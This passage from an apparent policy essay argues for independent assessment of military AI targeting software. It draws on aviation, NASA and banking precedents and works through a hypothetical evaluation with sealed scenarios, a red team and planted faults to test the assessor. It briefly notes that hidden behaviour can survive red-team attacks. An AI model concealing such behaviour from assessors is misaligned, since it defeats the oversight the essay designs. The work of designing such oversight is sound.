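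The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because they know the design better than government inspectors do and the FAA has too few engineers to examine everything. Airliners became much safer during decades when regulators relied on this delegation, so the practice can be reasonable.

Independent assessment failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and in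 a 2021 agreement with prosecutors it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's pilot-training officials about this change.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in 2020, describes pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Congress then required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, and made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with these employees' work.

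The FAA still had the legal power to refuse the aircraft, but it no longer knew enough to use that power well. A fielding authority that relies on a supplier to summarize its own tests would have much the same problem.

| Requirement | NASA's programme | Bank validators | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical independence | Yes | Mostly; they should not have built the model | Weak; they worked with the designers |
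| Managerial independence | Yes, through the safety office | Partial; they work for the same bank | Weak; Boeing employed them |
| Financial independence | From the project, mostly | No | No |
| Access | Yes | Good for the bank's own models, often limited for a vendor's | Excellent |
| Competence | Yes, but for too few projects | Varies from bank to bank | High |
| Power to delay or stop | Little; it reports to those who decide | Depends on the bank | Yes, on paper |
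| Duty to report outside | To the safety office | To senior managers | To the FAA, under pressure from Boeing |

### Secrecy and an enemy

Secret systems can still be assessed independently. The US Navy used the classical arrangement for its Trident missile submarines, which are among its most secret systems. One naval laboratory wrote the software, and another verified it. Because both belonged to the Navy, the arrangement protected the work from pressure from the programme but not from the Navy itself.

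Feedback from real use is harder to get in military operations than in banking or aviation. A bank can compare a model's forecasts with its actual losses every day, and investigators publish their findings after an airliner crashes. Armies often don't learn whether the software identified a target correctly, so a military assessor has to depend more on tests before use and on investigations of randomly chosen strikes.

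None of the three precedents involved an enemy trying to corrupt the system. A military assessor therefore also needs a team that attacks the system. Hidden behaviour can survive even these attacks, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, so a good result is evidence only about the attacks the team tried.

Few people should see the assessor's files, but at least two organisations should hold a copy. Otherwise, the ministry could suppress an unwelcome report by classifying it and losing the only copy.

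### An assessment of the bridge planner

Suppose an assessor had examined the software that generated the three plans for the bridge, a year before the commander used it. All the figures in this example are invented.

The army first proposes a *permitted use*, and the fielding authority signs it. The software may suggest ways for a brigade to close a road to military traffic, but only in open country, with no building within 500 metres of any strike and at least an hour for the staff to decide. The rule covers all buildings, not just occupied ones, because a map can show where buildings are, but their occupants come and go. A bridge beside a village, with 20 minutes to decide, is outside the permitted use.

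The authority also defines a harmful recommendation as one that would hit civilians or friendly troops, or break the commander's orders, if the brigade carried it out as written. It will tolerate harmful recommendations in fewer than 2 percent of cases. The assessor can advise on whether a test could show that the system meets that limit, but someone who answers to the public should set it.

Next, the assessor gets *access* to a complete copy of the system, including its machine evaluator, on a closed network. It takes a digital fingerprint of every file so that anyone can later confirm that the brigade received the version the assessor tested. The fingerprint can't cover the memory that an agent builds up in service.

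Officers and analysts with no part in the programme then write 300 *sealed scenarios*, which are hidden from the developers. The scenarios are drawn from the full range of permitted terrain, seasons, enemies and gaps in the data. Each has its own location and records, to keep the results as independent as possible. The writers decide what would count as harmful in each scenario before they see any output. They also lodge a digital fingerprint of the scenarios and marking rules with the national auditor, so the assessor can't change the marking once the results are in.

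The assessor keeps two other sets of cases separate. One tests whether the software refuses requests outside the permitted use. The other contains forged reports and doctored documents from the attack team. The attack team's successes don't belong in the main percentage, because an enemy can repeat a trick that works.

The first run of each scenario counts towards the main result. Suppose three of the 300 runs produce a harmful recommendation, or 1 percent. The true rate could be higher. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which three or fewer harmful results would occur only 5 percent of the time:

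**Σ C(300, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, adding up k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives p ≈ 2.6%**

Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* scenarios out of 300. The assessor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 2.6 percent, and so can't conclude that the software meets the 2 percent standard, even though its observed rate is half that. Six harmful results in 600 scenarios would have been just enough to support that conclusion, but only if the assessor had planned on 600 from the start.

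The programme's managers might point out that all three failures involved railway bridges and offer to exclude railway bridges from the permitted use. This could be a sensible limit, but the assessor would need to test the narrower use on new scenarios, because any system can get a perfect score if its managers may remove the cases it got wrong.

The assessor then runs each scenario nine more times. If the same three scenarios fail every time and the rest never do, engineers probably have a specific fault to look for. If instead 30 scenarios each fail in about one run out of ten, the software is erratic, even though the average failure rate is still 1 percent.

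The next step is to test the software with the officers who use it. Brigade staff work through an exercise at their usual pace, with 40 harmful plans from the repeat runs and the attacks mixed in as planted errors. Suppose they reject 30 of the 40. With so few plans, the true rejection rate could be as low as about 60 percent. If we take the pessimistic end of both results, 2.6 percent of recommendations would be harmful and staff would approve 40 percent of those, so about 1 in 100 recommendations would be both harmful and approved.

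Staff from another brigade plan the same 300 scenarios without the software. If 3 percent of the plans they approve are harmful, the authority has a reason to use the software even though it failed the standard. If only 0.2 percent are harmful, the authority should leave the planning to the staff.

The assessor sends its report to the programme, the fielding authority and the legislature's defence committee on the same day. The report describes the failures, what the assessor did not test, and any disagreement within the team. A public summary gives the permitted use, the number of scenarios and the main results, but not the scenarios.

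Finally, the authority sets an *expiry date* for its approval, perhaps six months away, or sooner if the model or a data source changes. After that, nobody may act on the software's plans until the authority renews the approval. In an emergency, the authority could extend it for 30 days, in writing and under its own name.

The commander would not have learned from any of this that families had come home. But either the software would have had to block strike planning beside the village, or she would have known that she was using it for something nobody had approved.

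### Two teams and 25 faults

Someone also has to check whether the assessor is competent. One method is to give two teams the same copy of the system and forbid them to share their findings. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 25 different faults.

Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count how many in the next catch have marks. Here the second team found 10 of the first team's 20 faults, which is half. If it also found half of all the faults in the system, then its 15 are half of the total:

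**Estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30**

About five faults would still be unknown. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and the total number of faults could plausibly be as high as 36. The overlap also indicates how thorough each team was, since the first team found two-thirds of the faults that the second found, and the second found half of those that the first found. If the second team had worked alone, its list of 15 might have looked thorough.

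The estimate assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other fault to be found by the second. In practice, both teams will find the obvious faults, and both may miss the same subtle ones. Suppose the system has another 15 faults that appear only when its memory is several weeks old, and both teams start with an empty memory. The true total is 45, but the teams' lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so the second team should have different training, tools and sources from the first.

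The estimate can instead be far too high. If the teams divide the system between them to save time, they will find few of the same faults, so both teams have to examine the same parts of the system.

### Who checks the checker?

If an audit office compares the two teams' lists, somebody should presumably check the audit office. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on the design of institutions, took up this problem in his prize lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?". People who enforce rules may take bribes or ignore violations, and so may anyone appointed to watch them. Every guardian therefore seems to need a guardian. Hurwicz suggested that the chain can end with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them. Most defence ministries probably have such people, but it is hard to identify them in advance or to make sure they get the job.

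In "But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?" (2012), the economist David Rahman proposed a solution that relies less on the monitor's integrity. The employer occasionally asks a worker in secret to shirk, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. An audit office could similarly hide ten known faults in a copy of the system before giving it to the assessor. If the assessor reports only four of them, the office has evidence that the assessor is missing or withholding faults, without repeating the assessment.

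Adding more layers of checkers soon becomes poor value. Suppose a system has 100 faults and each checker catches 80 percent of those that remain. The first catches 80, the second 16 and the third about 3. The fourth catches less than one and costs as much as the first. This estimate is optimistic because each checker is farther from the system than the one before, and from the third onward they are probably reading reports about other reports.

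A few bodies that check one another can do better. The assessor examines the system, and the audit office tests the assessor by hiding faults for it to find. The supplier can dispute findings it thinks are wrong, and officers who use the software can report problems directly to the assessor. The legislature's committee can question the audit office and compare the assessor's predictions with what later happened in operations. Each body has some reason to expose another's mistakes, so none has to be perfect.

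These bodies can still fail together, because they may all depend on the same defence budget and people may move between them during their careers. They can also disagree indefinitely, while a headquarters needs to know whether it may use the software. One named person therefore has to make the final decision and be able to lose the job over it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a specific person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helps to select the target. The fielding authority should be accountable in the same way for the system, and should have to give written reasons for overruling the assessor.

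If a named person, rather than a process, is responsible for the decision, the legislature can summon that person and ask what the assessor's report said. Naming someone doesn't guarantee a good decision, and ministers are good at shifting blame to junior officials.

### Secrecy, delay, expertise and capture

An outside assessment would pose a real but small risk to secrets, and defence ministries may object to it for that reason. It would give a few dozen cleared people access to one closed network, while more than 100,000 people already use Maven. The public summary could also help an enemy slightly, but an enemy would learn much less from the fact that the software produced three harmful plans in 300 than from knowing which three. A ministry that withholds even the number is mostly protecting itself from embarrassment.

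*Delay* is a more serious objection. If two people need a day to write a good scenario, 300 scenarios take 600 person-days, or three months for a team of ten. The remedy is to write scenarios before any particular system arrives, and to keep replacing those that developers have seen. The assessor could then examine a new model in weeks. The new bank guidance also allows for urgent cases in which a bank uses a model before validating it. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An army could do the same, provided the exception also has an expiry date.

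Assessors may also cause needless delay. The public will blame them if they approve a system that kills civilians, but will probably never hear of the soldiers who died because a good system arrived late. Assessors therefore have a reason to keep asking for one more test. A deadline for the report would help, and so would the comparison with staff who plan without the software, because it shows what is lost by waiting.

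*Expertise* is scarce, and AI companies can pay far more for it than governments do. Contractors made up 224 of the 273 staff in NASA's programme in 2014. NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026) reprints a memo from May about bringing essential technical posts into the civil service. Contractors are quicker to hire, but a firm that assesses one system may hope to help build the next. A military assessor could borrow specialists from companies for a fixed period, bar them from work on their own employer's products, and keep the final judgement with permanent staff. It wouldn't need many people who can train a large model. Assessing the bridge planner mostly requires officers, statisticians and people who can recognise the signs that residents have returned to a village.

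Some of those permanent staff will grow too close to the programmes they assess, a problem known as *capture*. It usually happens without bribery. People who work together for years come to see problems the same way, and an assessor may want to stay on good terms with the only office that can grant access. Multi-year funding from the legislature and regular rotation of staff would reduce the risk. An ally's assessors could form one of the two teams, since they may already have clearance and their promotion doesn't depend on the programme's success.

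An assessor's record gives some warning of capture, a point made in the 2011 bank guidance. If an assessor has examined 20 systems and never delayed or restricted one, the systems may all have been excellent, or the assessor may have been captured. The audit office should then check how many faults the assessor found among those the office had hidden as a test.
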